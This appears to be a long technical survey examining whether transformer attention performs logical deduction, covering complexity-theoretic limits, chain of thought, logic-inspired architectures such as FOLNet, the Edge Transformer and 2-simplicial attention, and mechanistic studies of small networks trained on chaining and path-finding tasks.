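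Phan and Yamamoto also consider derivations that start from the facts. In this version, the key for a rule with two conditions has ½ for each condition, so the query matches the key with a score of 1 only if both are true. The attention scores do compute an "and" here, but the construction removes softmax and still needs a way to discard scores below 1.

### Long proofs in a single pass

The programs in this construction need one layer for each round of the derivation, and so does the hand-set BERT that performs forward chaining. A different network might need fewer layers, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any fixed number is enough for all Horn problems.

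Deciding what follows from Horn rules is P-complete. This means it is in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and every other problem in P has a simple translation into it. The translation exists because any polynomial-time computation corresponds to a circuit of logic gates, which Horn rules can describe. An "and" gate becomes the rule "g if x and y", and an "or" gate becomes the two rules "g if x" and "g if y". For "not", we use separate symbols for "x is on" and "x is off". Deciding whether the output follows from the inputs is then equivalent to running the circuit.

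A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in TC0. If such a transformer could answer every Horn question in a single pass, TC0 would equal P. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) listed the question as open.

Such beliefs have since become less safe. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results about what computers can't do quickly had relied, is false. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, confirming a limit that had been unproven since the 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered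 his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raised it to 96% after the second. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals P, so the limit on single-pass deduction still depends on the assumption that they differ.

We also can't use the limit to predict the length at which a particular model will fail, since it concerns problems that grow without end while the network stays the same. And the difficulty of a proof depends on more than its length. Suppose every rule has one condition, as in "b if a" and "c if b". We can combine these two into "c if a", and then combine the combined rules, so that each round doubles the distance covered. A chain of 1,000 rules takes about ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal use a result of this type, in which a transformer with enough padding can find paths through a graph if it repeats its layers a number of times proportional to the logarithm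 of the input's length. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to such shortcuts.

Rules with several conditions don't seem to allow a similar shortcut. Even repeating the layers (log n)² or (log n)³ times probably isn't enough to solve all Horn problems. If it were, every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution, which is considered unlikely.

### Writing the steps down

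A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the single-pass limit, because each new token goes back in as input for another pass. How much this helps depends on the number of tokens. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with log precision stays within TC0 if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the chain can grow polynomially and the heads average over ties, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which include Horn deduction. For rules without variables, a model could write down each fact as it derives it, and there are never more facts than symbols.

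In the general proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain of thought records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place, and reads the symbol from that token. The next step depends only on this symbol and the machine's state.

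Here attention works as a memory, retrieving what the transformer wrote earlier. The transformer can carry out long deductions because it repeats simple steps and records the results. This fits the associative-memory reading at least as well as the logical one. It also weakens the claim that the logical reading explains transformer reasoning, because the theorem that shows the most reasoning power for transformers doesn't use attention as a rule of inference.

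### Why a matching formula isn't deduction

In most of these theorems, the formula describes the network's behaviour. It is true of exactly the strings the network accepts. A network can match a formula perfectly without deriving any new statements from facts and rules.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 theorem applies to every log-precision transformer, including one with random weights. It also applies to the BERT that guessed the answers to logic puzzles from cues such as the number of rules. A shortcut like "answer yes if there are many rules" is easy to express with majority quantifiers, even though it is a poor way to reason.

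The same theorem also implies that, for any input, the transformer's answer is a single binary digit of the quotient of two whole numbers definable by first-order formulas. An equivalent formula in majority logic is no more evidence that transformers reason by logic than this result is evidence that they reason by long division.

A logic may correctly predict what trained networks can learn but be wrong about how they do it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares two logics that define the same sets of strings, the one with only "at some earlier position" and a version of C-RASP. To recognise a string of exactly 1,000 a's, the first needs a formula nested 1,000 deep, which translates into a transformer with 1,000 layers. The second can count and predicts that one layer is enough, as it was in the experiments. The first formula therefore gives the right answers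 but can't describe what the network computes.

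## Experiments with networks designed as logic operators

If transformers reason well because attention resembles a logic operator, then adding the operators they lack should make them reason better. A standard transformer has no operator like FOLNet's trans, which combines two relations into a third. Several groups have trained networks with such operators, and these usually beat the ordinary transformers they were compared to, though it is hard to tell which of the changes was responsible.

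### FOLNet on language tasks

In 2023, Chen tested FOLNet on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a review is positive. FOLNet first learned to fill in missing words in 16 GB of text from Wikipedia and books, then trained on labelled examples of each task. For comparison, Chen trained a new BERT with the same data and settings. This BERT averaged 82.7 on eight tasks, and the full FOLNet averaged 87.7.

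Chen also trained versions in between, so we can divide the gain of 5.0 points into steps.

| Change | GLUE average | Gain | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (control) | 82.7 | | 110M |
| Keep a vector of 12 numbers for every pair of tokens | 84.0 | 1.3 | 110M |
| Use these vectors to encode distances between tokens | 84.7 | 0.7 | 109M |
| Lengthen them to 64 numbers | 85.1 | 0.4 | 110M |
| Add the trans operator | 86.2 | 1.1 | 110M |
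| Add prod | 86.7 | 0.5 | 117M |
| Add mu | 87.3 | 0.6 | 124M |
| Add cjoin | 87.7 | 0.4 | 138M |

The first three changes account for almost half of the gain, and none of them adds a logic operator. After the first change, FOLNet has only the two operators that correspond to self-attention, and it encodes positions as BERT does. It differs from BERT mainly in having a lasting store of relations between tokens, which Chen suggests explains the improvement.

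Even that improvement may be partly due to a weak control. RTE and QNLI account for about four fifths of the 1.3 points. On QNLI, FOLNet scored 91.6 and the control, the new BERT, scored 88.2, but Google's original BERT had scored 91.7.

The trans operator provides the best evidence for the logical design, because adding it left the parameter count at 110 million. About two thirds of its gain came from RTE, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a short text. Accuracy on RTE rose from 74.7% to 80.9%, while the scores for grammar and sentiment barely changed, as we would expect if the operator helped with inference. However, RTE has only 277 development items, so the rise is 17 more correct answers, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. I would still take the effect seriously, because the three larger versions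 with this operator also scored above 81%.

The full set of operators performed worse when its results were limited to 12 numbers per pair instead of 64, scoring only 75.8% on RTE and averaging 85.6 on GLUE.

FOLNet's lead also shrank with scale. With 16 GB of text, FOLNet's base version led that of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with an improved training procedure, by 4.4 points on GLUE. With 160 GB the lead was 2.8 points, and between the large versions it was 1.7. A ceiling effect may explain part of the decline, since the large models already scored close to 90.

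### Six questions on FOLIO

FOLIO tests deduction more directly. In one problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. The model has to decide whether conclusions such as "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" are true, false or unknown. FOLIO has 1,004 training problems and 204 validation problems.

| Pretraining text and model size | FOLNet | Comparison model | Difference in questions |
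|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB, base | 64.2% | BERT, 57.8% | +13 |
| 160 GB, base | 64.2% | RoBERTa, 64.7% | −1 |
| 160 GB, large | 70.6% | RoBERTa, 67.7% | +6 |

Chen writes that FOLNet "consistently" shows stronger first-order reasoning and that it leads the large RoBERTa by 3.9 points. The paper's table shows a lead of 2.9 points, and the base model trained on 160 GB came out slightly behind. Training on ten times as much text improved the base model's GLUE score but didn't change its FOLIO score.

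A lead of 2.9 points on 204 questions is also well within sampling error. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/204), which is 3.2 points for FOLNet and 3.3 for RoBERTa. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.2² + 3.3²), or 4.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −6 to +12 points. Even a lead of 3.9 points would be less than one standard error.

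Both models answered the same questions, which usually allows a more precise comparison, but this requires knowing how often they disagreed, and Chen doesn't report that. Suppose only FOLNet was right on 18 questions and only RoBERTa was right on 12. Two equally good models that disagreed this often would differ by six or more questions 36% of the time. Even if the counts were 7 and 1, the probability would be 7%.

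The scores also come from the validation questions, because the test set wasn't available yet. Chen searched for the best training settings for each task, probably with those same questions, which would favour FOLNet if the baselines had a less thorough search. FOLIO therefore gives no good reason to think FOLNet deduces better than a transformer of similar size and training.

### Chains of family relations

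The CLUTRR benchmark gives a model a chain of family relations, each linking one person to the next, and asks it to infer how the first person is related to the last. Researchers train models on chains of two or three relations, or of two to four, and test them on chains of up to ten. This is a good test of forward chaining because, to solve the long chains, a network has to apply the same rules more times than it did in training.

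Chen gave FOLNet the relations as written stories. It beat BERT by 8 to 41 percentage points on chains longer than those in training. Oddly, its lead was larger, at 54 to 81 points, on chain lengths used in training. A lead of 81 points means that BERT got at most 19% right on a length it was trained on, so it had hardly learned the task. Its failure on longer chains is therefore weak evidence about whether it can generalise. The BERT scores came from an earlier paper, and Chen trained a matching control for GLUE but not for this test.

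FOLNet also beat a graph attention network by 10 to 20 points on chains of ten. This result is more informative because the graph attention network had the easier task. It was given the relations as a graph, while FOLNet had to extract them from a story. But Chen didn't test FOLNet on CLUTRR without the trans operator, so we can't tell how much the operator contributed.

An earlier design, the Edge Transformer, was tested with better controls. In *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021) compared transformers to a soft version of part of Prolog, a logic programming language. They interpreted attention as inferring one token's properties from those of others. To represent "Omar is the father of Paul", a transformer has to put both the relation and the other person into Omar's vector, and they suspected that this makes rules about relations harder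 to learn.

The Edge Transformer has a vector r(x, y) for every pair and no separate vectors for single tokens. Its triangular attention updates each pair by going through all possible intermediaries z. Leaving out a final matrix, the update is

a(x, y) = Σ α(x, z, y) · V₁r(x, z) ⊙ V₂r(z, y)

where the sum runs over z, V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The attention weight α depends on how well r(x, z) and r(z, y) match. For Omar and Rita, the term for Paul can combine "father of" with "parent of". In the logical reading, the product is the "and" of the grandfather rule and the sum is a soft "there is some z".

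Bergen and colleagues gave their networks the family relations as a graph. The Edge Transformer clearly outperformed two transformers that can take relations as input. One of these also stored and updated a vector for every pair of people, but computed it from the two people's vectors and not from other pairs. Storing relations is therefore not enough by itself for long chains.

They also removed parts of the Edge Transformer, tuned each reduced version again, and measured accuracy. These are the results for chains of ten:

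| Version | Trained on chains of 2–3 | Trained on chains of 2–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Edge Transformer | 58.1% | 92.1% |
| Values use only r(x, z), without the product | 30.7% | 75.2% |
| Scores compare r(x, z) with r(x, y) instead of r(z, y) | 51.4% | 78.7% |
| Separate weights in each layer | 55.3% | 90.2% |

Removing the product caused the largest drop. The network without it still stores relations and searches over intermediaries, so this is the most direct evidence from any of these designs that a component modelled on logic improves reasoning.

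The product mattered much less on language tasks. One task was to mark the grammatical relations in questions that combine familiar words in new ways. On one of three test sets, the Edge Transformer got 89.1% of the sentences entirely right, compared with 48.0% for a standard transformer. The Edge Transformer still got 84.5% without the product, but only 37.2% with separate weights in each layer, although the runs with separate weights varied widely and the researchers hadn't retuned the settings. Using the same weights in every layer fits the idea of applying the same rules in every round, but it is independent of how attention works.

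On COGS, where the task is to translate new sentences into logical formulas, the Edge Transformer scored 87.4% and a comparable transformer scored 78.4%. The Edge Transformer did equally well (87.8%) without the product, which is the part that resembles a logical "and".

*Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for the Edge Transformer's success by relating what it can express to first-order logic. This supports a claim about the capacity of triangular attention, a mechanism that standard transformers don't have.

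### Attention to two tokens at once

In another design, a token attends to pairs of other tokens. Clift, Doryn and colleagues introduced this in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (2019) and called it 2-simplicial attention, after the 2-simplex, or triangle. Each pair gets a weight. The attention head multiplies the two tokens' value vectors in each pair and returns the weighted sum of these products. Clift and colleagues interpret the product as "and" and the sum as "or".

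The test was a game in which the player walks around a grid, collects coloured keys and opens boxes that contain further keys. Each key works only once, and the last box needs two keys, which lie at the ends of two separate chains of boxes. Half of the puzzles contain an extra box, called a bridge, that uses up a key from one chain and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The rules follow linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it.

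The control was the same agent with ordinary attention. The researchers trained each type four times, for up to 5.5 billion steps, and on average the agents with the new attention won more often. Both types got stuck at a win rate of 85% for a while. Since the player can't fail a puzzle without a bridge, this means they were winning about 70% of the puzzles that had one. The researchers also trained the ordinary agent twice with four layers instead of two, and neither run got past 85%, so doubling the depth alone didn't replace attention to pairs.

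When Clift and colleagues examined their best agent, they found that it clearly used the new attention, especially for the player, the collected keys and the locks on the last box. But they couldn't match what it did to any logically correct strategy, and they left open whether it was reasoning logically. Designing a network around logical operations doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use them as logical operations.

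The computation needed for attention to pairs grows with the cube of the text's length. The 2019 agent avoided this by forming pairs only from two extra tokens that served as a scratch pad. At Meta, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) revived the idea on a much larger scale in *Fast and Simplex*. Each token attended only to pairs made of one token from a window of 512 nearby tokens and one from a window of 32. One layer in four used this form of attention. Their largest model had 176 billion parameters, of which 3.5 billion were active for any one token.

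The table gives the change in loss compared with a standard transformer of similar size trained on the same number of tokens. The loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answers, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Active parameters | GSM8k (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | MMLU-pro (harder questions) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8% | +0.2% | 0.0% | +0.9% |
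| 2 billion | −1.5% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −1.0% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.3% | −1.1% | −2.2% | −0.5% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the new attention changes how quickly loss falls as models grow, and estimate that the exponent of this relationship is 18.5% higher for GSM8k, for example. But each estimate uses only three model sizes, and the new attention's slightly worse results at the smallest size make its improvement with size look steeper. Between the two larger sizes, its advantage grew on GSM8k and MMLU-pro but shrank on MMLU and MBPP. The gains are also small, and the comparison holds the number of tokens fixed, not the amount of computation.

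One of their theorems shows how attention to pairs can express "there exist". The task is to decide, for each number in a list, whether adding two entries from the list to it can give a multiple of some M. Every matching pair gets the highest score, as does a dummy pair with a value of 0. If there are β matches, each with a value of 1, a sufficiently sharp head returns approximately β/(β + 1), which is 0 for no match, ½ for one and ⅔ for two. A threshold between 0 and ½ then gives the right answer for any number of matches. The dummy pair solves the problem in the example of teachers and their pupils, where the right threshold depended on the number of candidates. However, the theorem and the experiments use different formulas for the scores, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured gains.

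### Logical queries, and layers made of logical operations

*Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied queries to a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts such as who was born where. A query might ask for everyone who was born in a certain city and didn't study there. The network had to answer from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Of the 55 types of query, 32 appeared only in the test.

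The researchers scored each network by how high it ranked the correct answers, with 100 meaning that they always came first. On new types of query about known facts from one of the graphs, a method built on fuzzy logic scored 21.5. A transformer with the original position encoding scored 21.8, and one that encodes the distances between tokens scored 35.4. The change in position encoding made by far the largest difference and has nothing to do with logic, so the results undermine the simple idea that more logic means better reasoning.

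Earlier modifications that adapted transformers to the structure of queries had been tested only with the original position encoding, and Zheng and colleagues found that they didn't help transformers that used the better one. Their own design, TEGA, uses a query's logical structure to guide attention. They report that it substantially improves on transformers with the better encoding, including on new types of query. FOLNet's comparison with BERT raises the same concern, because encoding distances accounted for 0.7 points of its 5.0-point gain.

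A recent approach replaces parts of the transformer with logical operations without making it larger. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the feed-forward layer computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and combines them as

A and B = A · B

A and not B = A · (1 − B)

If A ("is a mushroom") is 0.9 and B ("is toxic") is 0.2, the second unit returns 0.72, a soft version of the rule that an edible mushroom is a mushroom and not toxic. The layer has as many parameters as the one it replaces. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) also builds the attention values from logical operations and compares the resulting 125-million-parameter models to a control trained on the same data with the same procedure.

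This is close to the comparison needed to test the explanatory claim, because it varies how closely the layers follow a logical pattern while keeping size and training the same. But half or three quarters of the feed-forward units in these models are still ordinary, to keep training stable. A model could therefore perform well by relying on those units for the difficult computations.

### Use in large models

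No large language model with a published architecture is known to use the trans operator, triangular attention or 2-simplicial attention outside of experiments. Roy and colleagues described the code for their models as "far away from being used in production". Companies don't describe all their models in detail, so some unpublished model might use a similar operator. But published designs, such as the mixed designs in the survey by Tan and colleagues, tend towards attention that needs less compute.

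Language models may lack these operators mainly because the operators require too much computation. Bergen and colleagues could train Edge Transformers only on inputs of up to about a hundred items, whereas language models read many thousands of tokens. Models can become good at reasoning without these operators, but the operators could still be useful.

The best-known use of a similar operator is in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers called the operator triangle self-attention. Roy and colleagues describe it as similar to the Edge Transformer's mechanism but motivated by geometry: the distances from x to z and from z to y limit the possible distance from x to y. Geometry and family trees both require combining two relations that share a member, so the success of such an operator is not evidence that the network treats the relations as statements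 in logic.

### More computation and more memory

Parameter counts understate how much more computation FOLNet does than BERT. FOLNet has 25% more parameters, but its feed-forward layers do almost twice as much work on a passage of 128 tokens. In each layer of the full base model, the feed-forward layer for pairs of tokens has about 33,000 weights and the one for single tokens has 4.7 million. The layer for pairs runs on all 16,384 pairs in the passage, so it needs about 540 million multiplications, compared with about 600 million for the layer for single tokens. At the 512 tokens used for FOLIO, the layer for pairs needs more than three times as many multiplications as the layer for single tokens.

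Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain FOLNet's advantage. The large BERT, which has 340 million parameters and also learned from 16 GB of text, averaged 84.1 on GLUE against FOLNet's 87.7. But its training settings were different, so a better control would be a larger transformer trained exactly like FOLNet and using the same total computation.

The store of relations is harder to separate from the logical operators because they depend on it. The trans operator needs existing relations as input and a place to put the result. The Edge Transformer ablations help separate the two because they keep the store and remove only the product. For FOLNet on GLUE, a similar test could keep the pair vectors and replace the trans operator with an operation that uses as much compute but doesn't combine relations through a shared token.

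These experiments test trans, an operator that transformers lack. If adding it improves reasoning, that shows combining relations is useful and ordinary attention doesn't do it well enough. Even in a perfect experiment, the improvement wouldn't show that join and assoc, the operators transformers do have, work as logic. It could even be evidence against that claim, because a transformer that already deduced relations reliably should gain less from a special operator.

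Testing Chen's explanation would require removing the logical character of ordinary attention while leaving the rest intact. The Edge Transformer allows a similar test to some extent, because its "and" is a product of two values, separate from the weights that select the intermediary. In ordinary attention, the supposed "and" is the multiplication of each value by its attention weight. This multiplication also lets a head take more from some tokens than from others, so without it the head could not fetch information.

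## What small transformers learn when trained on logic tasks

Training might not teach a transformer the shortcut of combining one-condition rules in pairs, or any correct method, as happened with the BERT that counted rules. Several groups have therefore trained transformers of two to twelve layers on logic puzzles and examined their internals to see what they had learned.

### Eight steps in five layers

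Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task built on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "ab" and later reaches another "a", the head finds the earlier "a" and returns the "b" that followed it. In the k-hop task, the network has to do this k times in a row, moving further back in the text each time. If "ab" stands for the rule "b if a", each hop applies one rule.

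In the string "hi gh fg ef de cd bc ab a", with spaces added for readability, the first hop from the final a leads to b, the second to c, and the eighth to i. A network that made one hop per layer would need nine layers, because the first layer only prepares for the hops. A construction by Sanford and colleagues needs five layers.

In the first layer, each token copies the token before it, so the b in "ab" records that it follows an a. In the second, each token attends to the most recent token that follows a copy of itself. The final a retrieves b, while the e in "de" retrieves f. In the third layer, the final a attends to b and copies what b retrieved, which is c. Every other token does the same, so each layer from the third on doubles the number of links each token has followed.

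| After layer | Final a has reached | The e in "de" has reached | Final a at one hop per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | f | b |
| 3 | c | g | c |
| 4 | e | i | d |
| 5 | i | (chain ends) | e |

The theorem gives the number of layers as log₂ k, rounded down, plus two, with one head per layer. This is right when k is a power of two. For other values, rounding up seems safer, because a token has reached only two hops after three layers and needs a fourth layer for the third hop. Sanford and colleagues also prove that the depth must grow with log k if the network is narrow enough relative to k. Their proof assumes a standard conjecture about parallel computing, which states that the number of rounds needed to distinguish one large ring from two half-sized rings grows with the logarithm of their size.

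The experiments used networks with two to six layers and 0.4 to 4.8 million parameters, trained on random strings of about 100 letters, with the number of hops, k, between 0 and 16. The two-layer network learned only the single hop. The three-layer network had an error rate below 1% for up to two hops, and the networks with four, five and six layers did well for up to four, eight and sixteen hops, respectively. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding one layer.

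Sanford and colleagues then compared where the heads attended with the positions one, two, three or more hops away. In one sixteen-hop example, the heads they plotted from layers two to six attended to positions one, one, two, three and eight hops away, while the construction predicts one, one, two, four and eight. Each layer had four heads, so a head they didn't plot may have attended four hops away. When the four-layer network attempted sixteen hops, it got 61% of the letters wrong, and its deeper heads had no clear target. This evidence comes only from matching patterns, because the researchers didn't change the heads' outputs to see whether the answers changed. They call the single example "not conclusive".

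This network doesn't fit Chen's picture, in which each layer is one round of forward chaining. Forward chaining would apply the rule "f if e" only after deriving e. This network computes "i if e" at the token for e by the fourth layer, before the final a has used that token. It combines rules with each other, going from "c if a" and "e if c" to "e if a". This is still valid deduction, so we can still read each layer as one round of logical deduction if we change what happens in a round. But a proof can then use more rule applications than there are layers.

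The network can combine rules without FOLNet's trans operator because each position leads to only one other, so its vector needs to hold just one pointer. If every letter led to two others, a token could reach 16 letters after four hops and 256 after eight, and its vector would have to store them all.

Sanford and colleagues attribute the result to parallelism. They prove that recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, need at least k layers for k hops unless they are very wide. Similar limits apply to several forms of attention that need less computation. On this account, transformers do well because all tokens can search the earlier text at the same time. The theorem would still hold if the pointers had nothing to do with logic.

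### Climbing a tree

A network can also come close to making one deduction per layer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, and each node has at most two children. The network receives a shuffled list of parent-child links, the root, and a goal at the end of a branch, and has to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

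Going down from the root, the network has to choose a branch at every fork, but climbing from the goal to the root involves no choices because every node has only one parent. The network does this climb internally before it writes its first node. The head in the first layer copies each parent into the token of its child, and the goal into the final token. From the second layer on, each head finds the link whose child is the node it has reached and copies the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads", and five of them in a row can climb five levels.

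To test this, they replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree where the head should have reached the same node. If the output contains only that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a match between attention patterns, because it tests what information the rest of the network uses.

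The algorithm is close to the backward derivation that Phan and Yamamoto built by hand. They require that no two rules share a conclusion, which is always true in a tree because no node has two parents.

Paths in these trees can have up to 15 links, so five heads aren't always enough. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, storing the partial paths in tokens it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas. The last two layers join these partial paths. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these tokens with values from other trees, the network's performance didn't change on paths of up to four links and hardly changed on paths of five, but it dropped sharply on longer ones. The network also has a fallback: it favours children of the current node that have children themselves. This is a good guess on long paths, where there are few wrong turns.

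Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) point out in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* that six layers would in principle be enough to follow 15 links if each layer doubled the distance covered. The order of the links may explain why this network didn't rely on doubling alone. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed inputs that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, so the link above a node comes later in the text. A token can't attend to later tokens, so most tokens can't look up their own next step. In the k-hop task, by contrast, each step in a chain leads to an earlier token by definition.

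Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the tree experiment after removing a bias in how the trees had been generated, and the main findings held up. They also tried a two-layer network without feed-forward layers. It got only 54% of the paths from root to goal right, because two layers are too few to trace the path back from the goal internally. When they let it write the path from goal to root instead, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the training data. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses how one-layer networks can get around the problem by writing the path from goal to root first and then reversing it.

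### Fetching premises and applying rules

These studies show that attention heads are essential to deduction, but what the heads do could be described as moving information. Shin and Matzinger investigated which part of a network performs the logic when training leaves the choice open. In their task, each token belongs to one of ten categories, and each pair of categories is assigned a random number. For every token, a one-layer network has to return the number assigned to the pair of categories that the token and its predecessor belong to.

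Shin and Matzinger's network had a much larger error when they steered it towards their hand-built solution, in which the match between queries and keys already gives the answer, than when they steered it towards fetching the predecessor. Without steering, it combined the two and did best. So attention can do part of the analysis even when it doesn't have to. However, their attention had no softmax, and the task was to look up random numbers in a table, which isn't deduction.

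In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on a logic task. The network reads a formula of ten clauses, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", with up to five variables in total, and decides whether all the clauses can be true together. It was right for 99.76% of new formulas.

The attention head in the first layer combines the two halves of each clause. In the second layer, 34 feed-forward units check whether particular assignments of true and false to the variables satisfy all the clauses. If any of these units is strongly active, the network answers "yes". The attention heads in the second layer shift the output towards "no" by about the same amount for every formula, so they contribute little to the decision beyond passing the clauses to the feed-forward units.

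Palumbo and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with short programs. Replacing the first layer changed at most about 4% of the answers, and replacing everything up to the 34 units changed about 1%. The account is less accurate about individual units, and gets the full pattern of active and inactive units wrong for up to 18% of formulas.

The network learned to solve this task by trying out the 32 possible assignments, although it could have used deduction. "x or y" means "if not x, then y", and if chaining such rules leads from x to "not x" and from "not x" back to x, the clauses can't all be true. High accuracy on a logic task is therefore not good evidence that a network draws inferences, let alone that its attention heads do.

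Maltoni and Ferrara provide the best evidence that attention can perform logical inference. One of their networks has two layers with a single head each and no feed-forward layers, so only attention operates between reading the input and choosing the next token. The network receives five rules, such as "A → B" and "B → C", and has to decide whether another rule follows from them. It writes out the chain before answering yes or no. After training on 3,072 examples, it got almost 100% of new ones right, although only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data.

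After the model writes "A →", the head in the second layer looks for a given rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. After the comma, it looks for a rule that starts with B. Both times, more than 99% of its attention goes to the correct token. At the end, it checks whether the queried conclusion appears anywhere in the chain, which is a "there exists" test. Averaging causes no trouble here because in a yes case the letter appears as a conclusion only once.

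When a rule has only one condition, there is no observable difference between applying it and retrieving what comes after it. A head that finds "A → B" and copies B outputs the right conclusion from A, but it would do the same with a list of names and telephone numbers. The k-hop task, the trees and the chains of Maltoni and Ferrara all consist of rules like this. A task can only distinguish inference from retrieval if it requires combining several premises. The task with the clauses does, and there the feed-forward layer combined them. So far, the evidence from small networks favours the usual view that attention retrieves information and feed-forward layers combine it.

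Still, the heads do more than recall stored patterns. When the output of one deduction head becomes the query for another, the second head returns the next node up, whereas an associative memory would return the same node again. But the two heads are different and sit in different layers, so this doesn't quite test what happens when a single head is applied repeatedly.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found one head that takes part in more than one step. Their network, which has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, reads short programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", mixed with irrelevant lines, and has to give the value of z. It answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

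Wu and colleagues traced the number 8 through the network by activation patching, replacing activations with those from a run in which the program had a different number. In programs where simpler cues didn't give the answer, the number moved from line to line along the chain, mostly in layers six to nine. One head in layer eight helped with both the second and the third step, as we would expect if the model had learned a general rule ("a variable has the value of whatever it is set equal to"), whereas separate heads for each step could each have learned their own rule. In chains of four assignments, they lost track of the number after the second, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

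Wu and colleagues also found that the network keeps numbers and variable names in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the number part between programs had the expected effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence for binding, and they describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. But as in Maltoni and Ferrara's task, each step needs only one premise.

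### Longer chains

None of these studies shows a network extending its method to proofs longer than those it was trained on. The test problems were new but the same size as the training problems. The trees always had 16 nodes, the programs had chains of one to four assignments, and Maltoni and Ferrara's output format has room for only five rules.

The algorithms suggest their own limits. With a fixed number of layers, doubling can cover only a fixed number of hops, and each deduction head climbs only one level. Trying every assignment scales even worse, because five variables have 32 assignments but twenty have more than a million, far too many for a feed-forward layer of 512 units to check this way. Writing out the steps avoids the limit on depth. Maltoni and Ferrara's head could continue as long as there is another rule to look up, provided that training on longer texts taught it to find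 rules in more positions.

A network may use shortcuts even on problems within the range of its training. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained a network to answer yes or no without writing out the chain, it memorized the training examples and did no better than guessing on new ones, even with six layers and about 150,000 examples. In an earlier version of their puzzles, a small network succeeded without writing anything out, but it did so by counting letters. Every valid chain in that version had all five rules and therefore six different letters, while every broken chain had seven.

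The network of Wu and colleagues went through a similar stage and never fully left it. Early in training, its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% because it had learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, where the answer often is. Later it learned to follow the chain. But when the answer is on the first line, the fully trained network still mostly copies it to the end by the second layer, without following the chain. It relies on the chain only when this shortcut would fail, so its 99.9% accuracy comes from two mechanisms, only one of which resembles reasoning.

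### Unseen facts and unseen rules

A rule of logic applies to all facts, including those that have never been part of a proof. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network can apply a rule this generally to facts it learned in training, without seeing them in the input text. For example, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" would have to give the birth year of Barack's wife in a single pass. The network in the study had eight layers and learned about 40,000 invented facts of this type, along with many of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them.

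After 14,000 training steps, a small transformer knew its training examples almost perfectly but got at most 9% of new conclusions right. When training continued for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on new conclusions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalization grokking. Grokking came sooner when the training data contained more conclusions for each basic fact, but the total amount of data made no difference.

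Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. Memorizing requires storing every fact and every conclusion, while reasoning requires storing each basic fact at most twice, once for the first step and once for the second. Training includes a mild penalty for large weights, which over time favours the solution that stores less, and each additional conclusion increases the storage needed for memorizing.

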